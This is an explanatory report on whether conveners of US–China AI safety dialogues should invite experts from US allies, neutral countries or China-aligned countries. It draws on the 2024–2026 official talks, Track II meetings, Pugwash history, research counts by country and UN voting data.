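# Choosing participants for US–China AI safety dialogues: experts from US allies, neutral countries or China-aligned countries

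## What these dialogues are and why nationality matters

A US–China AI safety dialogue is a meeting or series of meetings at which Americans and Chinese, sometimes with people from other countries, discuss how to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The harms discussed vary. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published in The Straits Times before the two presidents met in November 2026, listed attacks on infrastructure, help with building bioweapons, and loss of control over AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves). In *International AI safety dialogues*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy guide for organizers, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) wanted participants to concentrate more narrowly on catastrophes from "misaligned" systems, meaning very capable AI that pursues something other than what its makers intended.

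The convener of a dialogue organizes it and invites the participants. Some conveners are governments, and others are non-profits or groups of scientists. The best-known forerunner of these dialogues is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons.

An unofficial dialogue binds nobody, but it can produce a joint statement, personal contacts that outlast the meeting, and advice that participants take back to their governments and employers. Guest and colleagues expect much of the influence to come from participants' private conversations with their own organizations, but they also see a use for a public statement. If each country's experts know that the other's are worried too, it becomes harder to argue that safety measures are pointless because the other side will never reciprocate. Such statements occasionally become rules.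 In 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California drew up safety guidelines for recombinant DNA research (combining genetic material from different sources), and the US National Institutes of Health adopted recommendations from their summary statement. A more modest product is a bilingual glossary, which is useful because some AI safety terms have slightly different meanings in English and Chinese.

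### Three tracks

Diplomats classify these talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments. In Track 1.5 talks, officials attend in an unofficial capacity alongside outside experts. Track 2 talks are between non-officials who speak for themselves.

Track II meetings are unofficial, but participants may know their own ministers well. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to be closer to their government, on average, than Americans are to theirs, because Beijing has more influence over universities and companies. They would not exclude anyone for that reason, but they think this closeness may limit what Chinese participants can say and affect how everyone else interprets it. Pugwash had the same imbalance with its Soviet members.

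The track also determines how much control the convener has over who attends. The host of an intergovernmental meeting can choose which governments to invite, but each government picks its own delegates. In Track II, the convener picks the individuals and is responsible for the mix. The problem of nationality therefore arises mostly in unofficial dialogues, and to some extent in Track 1.5. "Nationality" is slightly imprecise here because Guest and colleagues refer to participants from US and Chinese *institutions*. By that definition, a Chinese citizen who works at a Californian university belongs to the American group.

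### Allies, neutrals and aligned countries

A third country is any country other than the United States and China. For a convener's purposes third countries fall into three groups.

A US ally is a country that the United States has formally committed to defend. This covers the members of NATO, including the United Kingdom and Canada, and countries with separate treaties, such as Japan, South Korea and Australia. This group is the easiest to identify because the commitments are in signed treaties.

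A neutral country is allied with neither power and keeps working relations with both. Singapore and Switzerland are the usual examples. Guest and colleagues say both have fairly good relations with Washington and Beijing, although they were recommending venues rather than participants. A neutral country can still lean towards one power on particular questions.

The third group is harder to define. Guest and colleagues write of "China-allied" countries, but China has hardly any formal allies. Its 1961 treaty with North Korea obliges each country to give the other military help if it is attacked, and scholars commonly describe this as China's only commitment of that kind. Russia and Pakistan, two of China's closest partners, have no mutual defence treaty with it. Taken literally, "China-allied" would therefore cover little beyond North Korea. "China-aligned" is a more workable term for countries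 that usually side with China politically, whether or not a treaty binds them. Applying it requires a judgement about each country's behaviour, so reasonable people could draw up different lists.

### The official talks, 2024–2026

Unofficial dialogues take place against the background of whatever the two governments are doing, and on AI the governments have stopped and started.

- May 2024, Geneva: officials from the two governments, with no third country at the table, held a first round of talks on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits that round with an agreement later in the year on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons.
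- Mid-2024 to May 2026: the formal talks on AI risk lapsed for two years.
- 13–15 May 2026, Beijing: Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to establish an intergovernmental AI dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that it would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and that talks could begin within four to eight weeks.
- 20–25 September 2026, New York and Washington: Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng took up AI during trade talks in New York on the 20th, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) records. Xi's state visit followed. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two sides agreed to establish an AI dialogue, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.
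- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi met for about an hour on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper.

The four to eight weeks turned into about eighteen. Geneva came more than two years before the New York session, though there is some confusion over which meeting was first. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the New York session the two countries' first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. The mechanism also shows a convener that the officials now in charge of the subject are the ones who negotiate tariffs.

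It is harder to tell how much the two governments have agreed. The White House announced the incident channel in September, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Yet after the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times described only an agreement in principle to explore a notification mechanism, with its scope and operation still unclear (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That sounds weaker than the September wording. Bessent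 also told CNBC that the presidents had agreed in China that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The talks have been friendlier in tone than in substance. After the Washington summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration tightened the rules on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips.

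It is uncertain whether a separate working session took place in November. In September Bessent spoke of senior officials meeting again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and a hotline, according to now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, so the Shenzhen summit might itself have been the promised November round. But *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, suggests a separate session, giving 27 November as the confirmed date of the next bilateral dialogue. It reports that preparations were under way inside the trade mechanism and that the two teams were still working on the agenda and the list of participants. Caixin's commentary of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), mentions the plan for a November round but gives no day. There seems to be no public account of a meeting on the 27th. We can be confident only that the governments planned a session. If it followed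 the September pattern, it was a meeting of officials and their staff, not of independent experts.

### The dilemma

These official rounds were bilateral by design, so there was no question of whom else to invite. Conveners of unofficial dialogues do face that question, and Guest and colleagues addressed it in a guide in October 2023, before the Geneva round. The guide covers dialogues that include people from at least US and Chinese institutions, exclude official representatives, and involve mainly participants with a technical background in AI.

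They recommend that organizers consider inviting people from a range of countries, even when the aim is to influence only the United States and China, for several reasons. Other jurisdictions have AI expertise and matter for global AI governance. Important stakeholders sometimes regard a forum of a few great powers as less legitimate. Including more countries may also make American and Chinese participants less inclined to treat the meeting as zero-sum. And it may protect participants at home, where a purely bilateral meeting can look like consorting with an adversary or conducting foreign policy without permission.

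Chinese specialists do not all agree about legitimacy. The newsletter's round-up of opinion from the week of the May 2026 summit includes an argument by Cai Cuihong of Fudan University that AI governance must include the Global South and not become a closed club of a few technological powers, which favours wider participation. It also includes an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank, whose authors held that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to lead the world towards an effective framework. That view could support starting with two countries.

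Guest and colleagues weigh two costs against the benefits. The first is that agreement gets harder, because more countries bring more views and incentives. The second, which creates the dilemma, is that many of the third countries with leading AI experts are US allies. Among the ten countries that had produced the most AI research, India was the only one besides the United States and China that they did not count as a clear US ally. A convener who invites the best people from third countries will therefore tend to invite experts from US allies.

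A rough measure of the result is the bloc balance, which is the number of seats that the United States and its allies hold minus the number that China and countries aligned with it hold. A meeting of eight Americans and eight Chinese has a balance of zero. Adding two British researchers, a Canadian and a Japanese, each invited purely on merit, raises the balance to plus four. Even if these four disagree with the Americans about nearly everything, the meeting can still feel stacked to the Chinese participants. Guest and colleagues think that an actor who believes a dialogue is biased against it is less likely to take up the recommendations, and that some of the people the convener wants may decline to come.

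As an alternative, they suggest deliberately inviting people from neutral or China-allied countries. More participants may then lack highly relevant backgrounds, which could lower the quality of the discussion or the influence of the event. The risk is to technical depth, meaning how far participants can draw on their own work to discuss AI systems, their testing and their failures. The choice is especially awkward for the kind of dialogue that Guest and colleagues recommend, because the more a convener insists on technical people, the fewer candidates there are outside the US alliance system.

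They don't resolve the dilemma. Overall, they expect that including a range of countries would generally be better, but they don't say whether allies or neutrals should fill the extra seats, or in what proportion. The guide is about forty pages long and covers the dilemma in four sentences and a footnote.

Some of this caution comes from their method. Little had been written about AI safety dialogues as such, so they relied on three other sources. The first was a literature review, which they describe as non-systematic, of comparable past events. From it they chose Pugwash, Asilomar and a series of cross-cultural workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. The second was the literature on Track II diplomacy, mostly two handbooks by experienced practitioners. The third was their own experience of AI governance, though they admit they had little experience of safety dialogues in particular.

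Guest and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. The handbooks deal mainly with violent conflict, often between groups inside one country. Chinese scientists had relatively little to do with Pugwash, so the Soviet Union is used as a stand-in for China. The cross-cultural workshops did not focus on catastrophic risk. Asilomar is the least helpful on nationality, since nobody there was trying to balance two blocs. Of its 139 participants, Guest and colleagues found only 12 from institutions in countries not allied with the United States (six Swiss, five Soviet and one Polish).

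A more important gap for choosing participants is that none of the three cases compares a meeting that included US allies with a similar one that included neutrals. The claim that third countries soften the sense of a zero-sum contest is plausible, but the works that Guest and colleagues cite alongside it show only that people often see the US–China relationship as zero-sum. The statement of the dilemma is best read as careful reasoning by informed people, which later evidence could strengthen or overturn.

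One of the three, Fynn Heide, also had a practical interest in the answer. He was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, one of the main series of such meetings. He had already helped to develop the first of these dialogues, held near Oxford. FAR.AI, which initially housed the forum, dates that meeting to 31 October 2023 in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, and the guide carries the same date.

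## Two countries or more: the first choice

A convener who invites only Americans and Chinese, in equal numbers, doesn't have to choose between, say, a Canadian and a Singaporean. The first question is therefore whether the dialogue needs third countries at all, which depends mostly on its purpose. Two countries are enough to arrange how one government warns the other about an AI accident, but if the dialogue is meant to write rules for other countries, those countries need a say in them.

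### The case for inviting other countries

Guest and colleagues' reasons for widening work in different ways, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

The simplest reason to include other countries is expertise. Some of the people who test advanced AI models work in third countries, and a two-country meeting would lack their knowledge. In November 2024, a broad range of countries launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to share methods for testing advanced AI. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, regret that the network left out China. A wider dialogue could therefore give Chinese specialists contact with government testers they do not meet through the network.

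Legitimacy depends on whether those outside the meeting accept its results, and a government is more likely to accept a rule that it, or a country like it, helped to write. The evidence is mostly what Chinese officials and experts say they want. According to the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation at the May 2024 Geneva talks said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and that small circles, or the United States and its allies, should not dominate the process. Chinese experts tend to agree. Adding only US allies would therefore widen the meeting without making it more legitimate in Chinese eyes. The newsletter's author, a former practitioner of international law, doubts that the UN can deliver much, since it has produced no treaty on cybersecurity or data governance.

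Including participants from other countries might make the discussion less zero-sum. When only the two rivals meet, one side complains about chip controls, the other answers with a complaint about surveillance, and the meeting is soon about their relationship. Participants from elsewhere have their own reasons to worry about AI and can bring the conversation back to it. There is good evidence that two-country talks get sidetracked. Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing in September 2026, recalls past US–China talks that turned into "energetic airings of grievances". There is much less evidence that including other countries helps.

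Including participants from many countries may not give them much political cover. By 1962 people from 25 countries had attended the Pugwash conferences, yet Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe Western members who still had to answer charges that they were naive or communist "stooges". A purely US–Soviet group might have fared worse. The organizers also sought protection by trying to choose Western scientists from across the political spectrum, including some with ties to the establishment. This suggests that a participant's reputation at home may provide more cover than a long list of nationalities.

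### The case for two countries only

Agreement should be easier with only two delegations, and MacCarthy and Schonander want to make it easier still by removing the bargaining. In the government talks they propose, each side would explain how it tests models for particular dangers and what it does about the results, and neither would have to give anything up. They base the proposal on the 2024 Biden–Xi statement on human control over nuclear weapons. They say each government had its own reasons for the policy, and the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

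That is a fairly weak precedent for harder subjects. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official US–China dialogues, and six people who work on AI safety or in Track II meetings, to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The second group was more hopeful about nearly everything. These are tiny samples drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the gap should worry conveners, who tend to belong to the more hopeful group.

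Confidentiality is the second argument for a small format. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) describes two kinds of leak: participants might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or they might reveal how capable their country's systems are against their government's wishes. They could do this on purpose, to build trust, or by accident while discussing where companies are investing in research. Even safety work can carry the risk. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model towards answers that people prefer, which makes it easier to steer but also more useful to whoever owns it.

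More participants create more ways for information to get out, but a convener can reduce that risk by choosing safer topics. Guest and Williams, who are concerned with the agenda rather than the guest list, recommend topics such as lessons from outside audits of AI models or "red lines" that developers should not cross. A convener who follows that advice has much less reason to exclude third countries. The exception among their topics is how to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading to third countries while still sharing the benefits. Washington and Beijing may well want to discuss that alone, and the third countries would have good grounds to object.

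The final argument for a two-country format is that it leaves more seats for people with direct access to the two governments, who can brief officials before a meeting and report back afterwards. The meetings described below support this argument better than the other two. But the access comes from individual participants' connections, and including someone from a third country, such as Switzerland, doesn't weaken those connections.

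### Geneva, May 2024

No third country took part in the Geneva talks, but they still produced little technical discussion. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch. They say the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. The conversation then moved towards politics and trade.

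The Chinese delegation included officials from bodies that deal with technology as well as diplomats. Geopolitechs reports that it had people from the science ministry, the industry and information technology ministry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation, although the arms control department handles global negotiations on AI. According to Geopolitechs, this choice suggests that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of managing US–China relations. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides agreed that AI brings risks and opportunities and needs global governance, but they reached no other consensus.

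Accounts of the American delegation also differ. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes technical expertise as "sorely lacking in Geneva" and the channel as led by generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff. This is hard to reconcile with MacCarthy and Schonander's description of the team as technical experts. Chhabra and Center both had technology in their job titles, so they knew the policy side of the subject, but neither account names anyone whose job was testing AI models. Calling the Americans "technical specialists" is probably generous, even if they were closer to the subject than the Chinese delegation.

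In either version, leaving out third countries did not secure technical depth. Asia Society thinks both governments have a deeper problem, an "expertise-authority gap". In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows a great deal about testing advanced models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. Security agencies have more authority but less of that skill. China has no clearly empowered body for evaluating the most advanced models. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that governments send senior officials and technical experts together. The convener of an unofficial dialogue can more simply match participants before sending invitations, so that if the American list includes someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities, the Chinese list does too.

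### Thailand and Beijing

An unofficial meeting in Thailand the same month went into much more detail. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes a series of dialogues in which former officials and other experts had been discussing military AI since around 2018. The Americans included Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

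A former senior US official recalled that the Chinese participants had at first preferred to discuss broad principles. The group then worked through imaginary incidents between two countries, "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land". In one, an automated weapon hits an aircraft and kills the other country's pilot because of an error in the algorithm. The participants saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country responsible had already done a lot of work on safety standards and transparency. That led them to discuss details, starting with definitions of autonomous weapons, which turned out to differ between the two sides, and moving on to how militaries should test AI and investigate accidents. The Americans hoped to finalize a set of proposed testing standards in Thailand.

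They also had the access expected from the two-country format. The American team met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards. One participant was fairly confident that without earlier Track II talks, AI would not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in 2023. The former official assumed that every meeting included somebody collecting intelligence, and didn't mind, because a report sent through intelligence channels would carry the group's ideas to Beijing faster. Confidentiality therefore seems less important, at least when the participants want the other government to hear them.

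All of this comes from interviews that people gave about their own project before the Thailand meeting. The interviews describe how they worked, but don't show whether the two sides adopted the standards. It also isn't certain that the series was strictly bilateral, since the former official spoke of the Chinese discussing details with "American and international experts".

The Thailand group's expertise was largely military, as is common in these dialogues. After the Geneva talks, Xu and Sun complained in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders* that most participants in recent Track II dialogues on AI were foreign-policy and military professionals, with very few scientists or people from industry. They feared that such meetings would concentrate on geopolitics and neglect technical problems. They gave no count, so the size of the imbalance is unclear, and it may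 have changed. By September 2026, according to Kimmel, the Beijing-based organization Concordia AI had counted twelve Track II dialogues between China and Western countries. The complaint only partly fits the Thailand series, because its participants did discuss testing and error rates, though for weapons and not for the general-purpose models that most worry AI safety researchers.

A more commercial group met in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) lists eight Americans and about sixteen Chinese. The Americans included an insurance executive, investors, the policy head of a technology trade association and two specialists on Chinese technology policy. The Chinese included semiconductor experts and several scholars of AI governance. Industry was well represented, but judging by their job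 titles, hardly any participants built or tested advanced AI models. That is understandable, since the dialogue, then in its eighth round, also covered chips and mobile networks.

The two sides had no trouble producing a joint text with several pages of recommendations, including one that neither country should launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres. This supports the claim that two delegations can agree easily, at least when they are unofficial.

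Surprisingly, the participants in this two-country meeting recommended bringing in other countries. They wanted both governments to promote red lines for AI safety, under the UN and elsewhere, and to invite countries such as the United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore to discussions of extreme AI risks. If each of the three had one seat, the bloc balance would rise by two, because the United Kingdom and Canada are US allies and Singapore is neutral. The Chinese delegation still accepted the wording, which suggests that a US ally is not automatically unwelcome, although the delegation was agreeing to name countries for future talks, not approving individual guests. The participants also asked for more technical experts on government delegations, and for a separate dialogue in which leading AI companies and safety experts would discuss loss of control over AI, free from "bilateral pressures".

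### The Soviet–American study group

Pugwash scientists faced the same choice in the 1960s and ended up using both formats. According to *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig 1996), the idea of a separate US–Soviet study group first came up at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. Kubbig explains that Pugwash worked well as a forum, but scientists needed smaller and more effective forms of cooperation if their expertise was to influence politics. *RG XXI-B*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' guide to the project's archive, gives the goal as joint study and discussion of arms control. The founders, then, wanted sustained work on one subject by people their governments would listen to.

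The Americans began organizing in 1961, won money from the Ford Foundation in 1963 and held the first meeting, off the record, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964. It lasted two weeks, and a second followed in Moscow in 1965. The American committee generally met people from third countries separately, with a conference in Bavaria for Europeans in 1966 and another in New Delhi that year for Indians. A convener today could copy this by keeping the main dialogue to two countries and consulting other countries' experts in their own meetings.

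The small format proved less durable than the large one. According to a U.S. State Department history, US–Soviet relations deteriorated in 1965 and came close to a freeze on the Soviet side for much of the next two years. Soviet scientists found it easier to attend Pugwash, so the Americans decided to use it as the channel for the time being. A small group met again in Moscow in December 1967, under Pugwash auspices. The meeting was labelled multinational, but everyone who spoke was American or Soviet.

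The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967) records an exchange that the smaller meeting made possible. Seven Americans and ten Soviets discussed anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences, which shoot down incoming missiles. The Americans argued that such defences would drive the arms race because each side would build more offensive weapons to get through them, and gave their own country's multiple-warhead missiles as an example. A Soviet specialist disputed this, and the group debated how far each side could cut its missiles and still deter the other.

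Both groups had close links to their governments. Paul Doty, the Harvard biochemist who led the Americans, told the Soviets that his group's views on the strategic balance were close to the administration's, though its members spoke as individuals. Several Soviet observers sat at the back and took no part in the discussion. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies among them a colonel general from the General Staff and a deputy chairman of the commission that oversaw the arms industry. Before the meeting, Doty (1967) wrote to the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that Soviet contacts said they had cleared the idea with Premier Kosygin.

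Such closeness also attracts suspicion. A National Security Council (1967) note on the invitation called it a sign of interest but warned that it could be a "fishing expedition" before official talks. Politics also entered the discussions, even though the group was small and made up of scientists, and the Vietnam War divided the two sides more sharply than chip controls did in Geneva. On the first morning, the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa called the war a great gulf between them, and the Soviet chairman said he could not imagine an arms agreement while the fighting risked a military confrontation.

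Kubbig credits Pugwash and the study group together with a major part in changing Soviet thinking before the ABM Treaty of 1972. The smaller format's own contribution is hard to judge, because the same American Academy ran US participation in Pugwash from 1961, as Boyd (2022) notes, and Doty was active in both. The two formats also depended on each other. The idea for the small group arose at the large conference, which kept contact going when bilateral meetings stopped. When those meetings resumed in October 1969, the scientists met in Moscow the day after a Pugwash conference ended in Sochi. A convener who cannot decide between the formats can have both at little extra cost by adding a private US–Chinese session to a larger meeting.

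### Matching the format to the purpose

Adding a country later is usually easier than asking one to leave, which favours starting small when the purpose allows it. MacCarthy and Schonander think the official talks could similarly grow over time into a wider network of specialists from many governments. Starting small makes less sense for a public warning, because there is little to keep secret and a broad list of names makes the warning harder to dismiss as one side's propaganda.

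The table lists a suggested starting point for each of four common purposes. If a dialogue has several purposes, the convener can run separate sessions with different guests. Unofficial participants can prepare proposals for any of the four purposes, but only governments can operate a hotline or adopt binding rules.

| Purpose | Format to start with | Who needs to be there | Main reason | Main weakness |
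|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Two countries: official talks, with Track II meetings to work out procedures | Officials who can act on a warning, and specialists who can explain what went wrong | The two governments have to run the channel themselves | Either side may ignore it. During the 2023 balloon incident the Chinese military did not connect a call from the US defence secretary, as Kimmel recalls |
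| Shared technical understanding | Two countries if discussion may touch on unpublished capabilities; otherwise add a few specialists from third countries | People who build or test AI systems, matched on both sides | Technical depth matters more than the number of countries | Diplomats may fill the seats, or trade disputes the agenda |
| Public warning | Several countries, Track II | Scientists with a strong reputation at home, from more than one bloc | Breadth adds credibility, and confidentiality matters little | More signatories may mean vaguer wording |
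| Wider rules | Many countries, including developing ones, with US–Chinese preparation if useful | Governments that would apply the rules, with technical advisers | Countries are more likely to accept rules they helped to write | Agreement is slow, and the two powers may prefer different forums |

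## Where the experts are and how their countries align

The dilemma depends on the claim that most third countries with leading AI experts are US allies. Guest and colleagues supported it with a single count, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, in which India was the only exception in the top ten. The count dates from 2022, so it describes the field before ChatGPT. It also covers all AI research, including work such as using AI to sort X-rays, and researchers in those areas may not have much to contribute to a meeting about catastrophic risk.

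### Counting papers

Newer counts of all AI research are a poor guide to whom to invite. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, China had 17.8% of AI papers in 2024, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%. That puts India ahead of the United States, but 39% of the papers had no identified country, more than those three shares combined. Digital Science's *Research on artificial intelligence* lists Brazil, Iran and India among the established strongholds of AI research, with at least 10,000 papers each. Neither Brazil nor Iran comes near the top in the counts that matter more for these meetings.

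Safety research makes up only about 2% of AI research, according to *Still a drop in the bucket* from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), CSET's data project. ETO has also counted AI safety papers by country for 2019 to 2024. The United States leads with 11,829, followed by China with 6,772, then Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Canada, Australia, France, Italy and Japan. Apart from the two powers, India, with 2,327 papers, is again the only one of the ten that is not a US ally, so the 2023 claim also holds on this more relevant measure.

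It holds up less well among the most influential papers. A second ETO list appears to cover only highly cited work, since it has about a tenth as many papers and ETO defines "highly cited" as the top tenth. Singapore ranks seventh on that list with 165 papers, behind Canada, and India has 100, the same number as Italy. Singapore's papers average 227 citations, close to the American average of 235. Researchers at Nanyang Technological University contributed to 75 of the 165, so a convener looking for Singaporeans may keep meeting the same few research groups.

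India's position is almost the reverse. Its output of safety papers grew roughly sixteenfold over the period, but those papers average 13 citations, compared with 48 for American ones. Recent papers have had less time to attract citations, which probably explains part of the gap.

On either list, non-allied countries have about 18% of the papers credited to third countries in the top ten. The share is approximate because a paper with authors in two countries counts once for each.

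These counts have other weaknesses. AI safety research has no accepted definition, so ETO wrote a deliberately broad one and trained a model to find papers that fit it. The model sometimes includes papers that don't belong. The counts also leave out work published only in Chinese and research that companies or governments don't publish.

### Developers and government testers

Papers are a poor guide to who has built an advanced model. The AI Index chart credits the United States with 50 of the "notable" models released in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with five, and Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong with one each. It covers only selected places. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* page gives higher counts, 59 for the United States and 35 for China, but the order is the same.

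These figures weaken the case for inviting experts from US allies for their inside knowledge of the most advanced models. Most people with that knowledge work for American and Chinese companies, and the allies have few to add. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba alone released 42 of the 95 notable models of 2025. The British figure is misleadingly low, though, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

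Some countries that are not US allies also have AI developers, though not at the frontier. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi makes the Falcon models, and two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released an open model called Apertus in 2025. In Russia, Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sber have their own language models. People who have trained and tested a less capable system can still draw on their own work to discuss how such systems fail, so they have the required technical depth.

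Government testers are the third group of experts. The founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of these countries, only Kenya and Singapore are outside the US alliance system. India announced its own institute in January 2025. China had no official counterpart when IAPS first published *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, which instead identified five promising organizations, including Shanghai AI Lab. China has since presented a network of institutions, CnAISDA, as its counterpart.

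Counting institutes is a flawed way to locate experts because one institute may employ a hundred engineers and another may be a small office that coordinates university work. A convener needs to ask who runs the tests.

### Passport, employer and residence

Most of these figures describe where people work. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that CSET assigns authors to the country of the institution that employed them when the paper came out, not their country of origin. This matters a lot for India, which sends more AI researchers abroad than any other country, according to ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026).

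A convener should note each participant's citizenship, employer and residence separately. The employer largely determines what a participant knows and whom they can influence. Citizenship affects visas, and residence affects which government can put pressure on them after the dialogue. The employer is usually the best guide when balancing participants across blocs.

ETO's *Singapore's no exception* describes rapidly rising AI research collaboration between Singaporean and Chinese authors. Some of Singapore's papers therefore also count as Chinese, and a Singaporean guest may have closer professional ties to China than the word "neutral" suggests.

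Where experts work may also be changing. Stanford HAI reports that Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head, and that the number moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. If that continues, more of the experts a convener wants will be working outside the United States.

### Measuring alignment

The simplest test of whether a country is a US ally is whether it has a mutual defence treaty with the United States, but this test gives some strange results. Brazil is formally an ally because the Rio Treaty of 1947, in which countries in the Americas agreed to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, still covers it. Yet Brazil also helped to found the BRICS group with Russia, India and China. Israel does not count as an ally under this test because it has no such treaty.

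A country's alignment shows in how it votes at the United Nations, as well as in the agreements it has signed. Each year the State Department tells Congress how often other countries vote with the United States in the General Assembly. Its *Report to Congress on Voting Practices in the United Nations for 2024* gives a country one point for voting the same way as the United States, half a point if only one of the two abstains or if the country is absent, and no points for voting the opposite way.

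Brazil, for example, voted with the United States on 23 of the 95 contested resolutions and against it on 50. The other 22 were abstentions or absences, which count as half a point each, so Brazil scored 34 out of 95, or 36%. Israel scored 89%, Argentina 82%, Canada 74% and Austria 64%.

Cambodia, one of China's closest partners in Southeast Asia, also scored 36%. Agreement with Washington alone therefore can't distinguish a neutral country from a China-aligned one. A convener also needs to know how often the country agrees with Beijing. The State Department's report lists every member's vote on the 24 draft resolutions that divided the Security Council in 2024, so a convener can use the same formula to calculate agreement with each power.

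| Country | Agreement with the United States | Agreement with China | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 88% | 71% | +17 |
| Japan | 83% | 75% | +8 |
| Switzerland | 83% | 75% | +8 |
| Algeria | 65% | 90% | −25 |
| Russia | 33% | 75% | −42 |

Switzerland, a neutral country, has the same scores as Japan, a treaty ally. Russia agreed with China no more often than Japan did, partly because it abstained on many resolutions that China supported. Unlike Japan, Russia never cast the same vote as the United States on any of the 24. This is a small sample from one year, mostly about wars and sanctions, and Security Council members negotiate their texts to avoid vetoes, so classifying a country on this evidence alone would be rash.

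Another weakness of percentages is that they change with the agenda. A year with many resolutions on Israel makes most countries look further from Washington, even if no government has changed its views. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten published a method in 2017 that deals with this. They give each country a position on a line, called its ideal point, so that countries close together tend to vote alike. Each resolution has points on the line where support gives way to abstention and then opposition. The model estimates all these positions together and keeps the scale comparable over time by using resolutions that return almost unchanged from year to year. The distance between two ideal points measures how far two governments disagree. A convener would compare a country's distance from the United States with its distance from China.

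A country's alignment can change a lot in a short time. The Federal Reserve's *Fragmentation?* (2025) gives countries scores based on ideal points, and higher scores seem to mean closer alignment with the United States.

| Country | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Austria | −0.31 | 0.14 |
| Argentina | −0.89 | −0.46 |
| United Arab Emirates | −0.81 | −0.84 |

In two years Austria went from well below Australia to fairly close to it, while the United Arab Emirates hardly moved. A list of neutral countries drawn up for one dialogue may be out of date by the next.

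None of these scores measures alignment on AI. The General Assembly adopts about 72% of its resolutions without a vote, and in 2024 these included one American-led and one Chinese-led resolution on AI. Two resolutions on military uses of AI did go to a vote, but the United States and more than 150 other countries supported both, so these votes barely distinguish between countries. About 16% of the contested resolutions concerned Israel. Placing countries on a single line also combines many different disagreements. Bailey and Voeten noted in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting* (2018) that models of this kind had until then used only one dimension.

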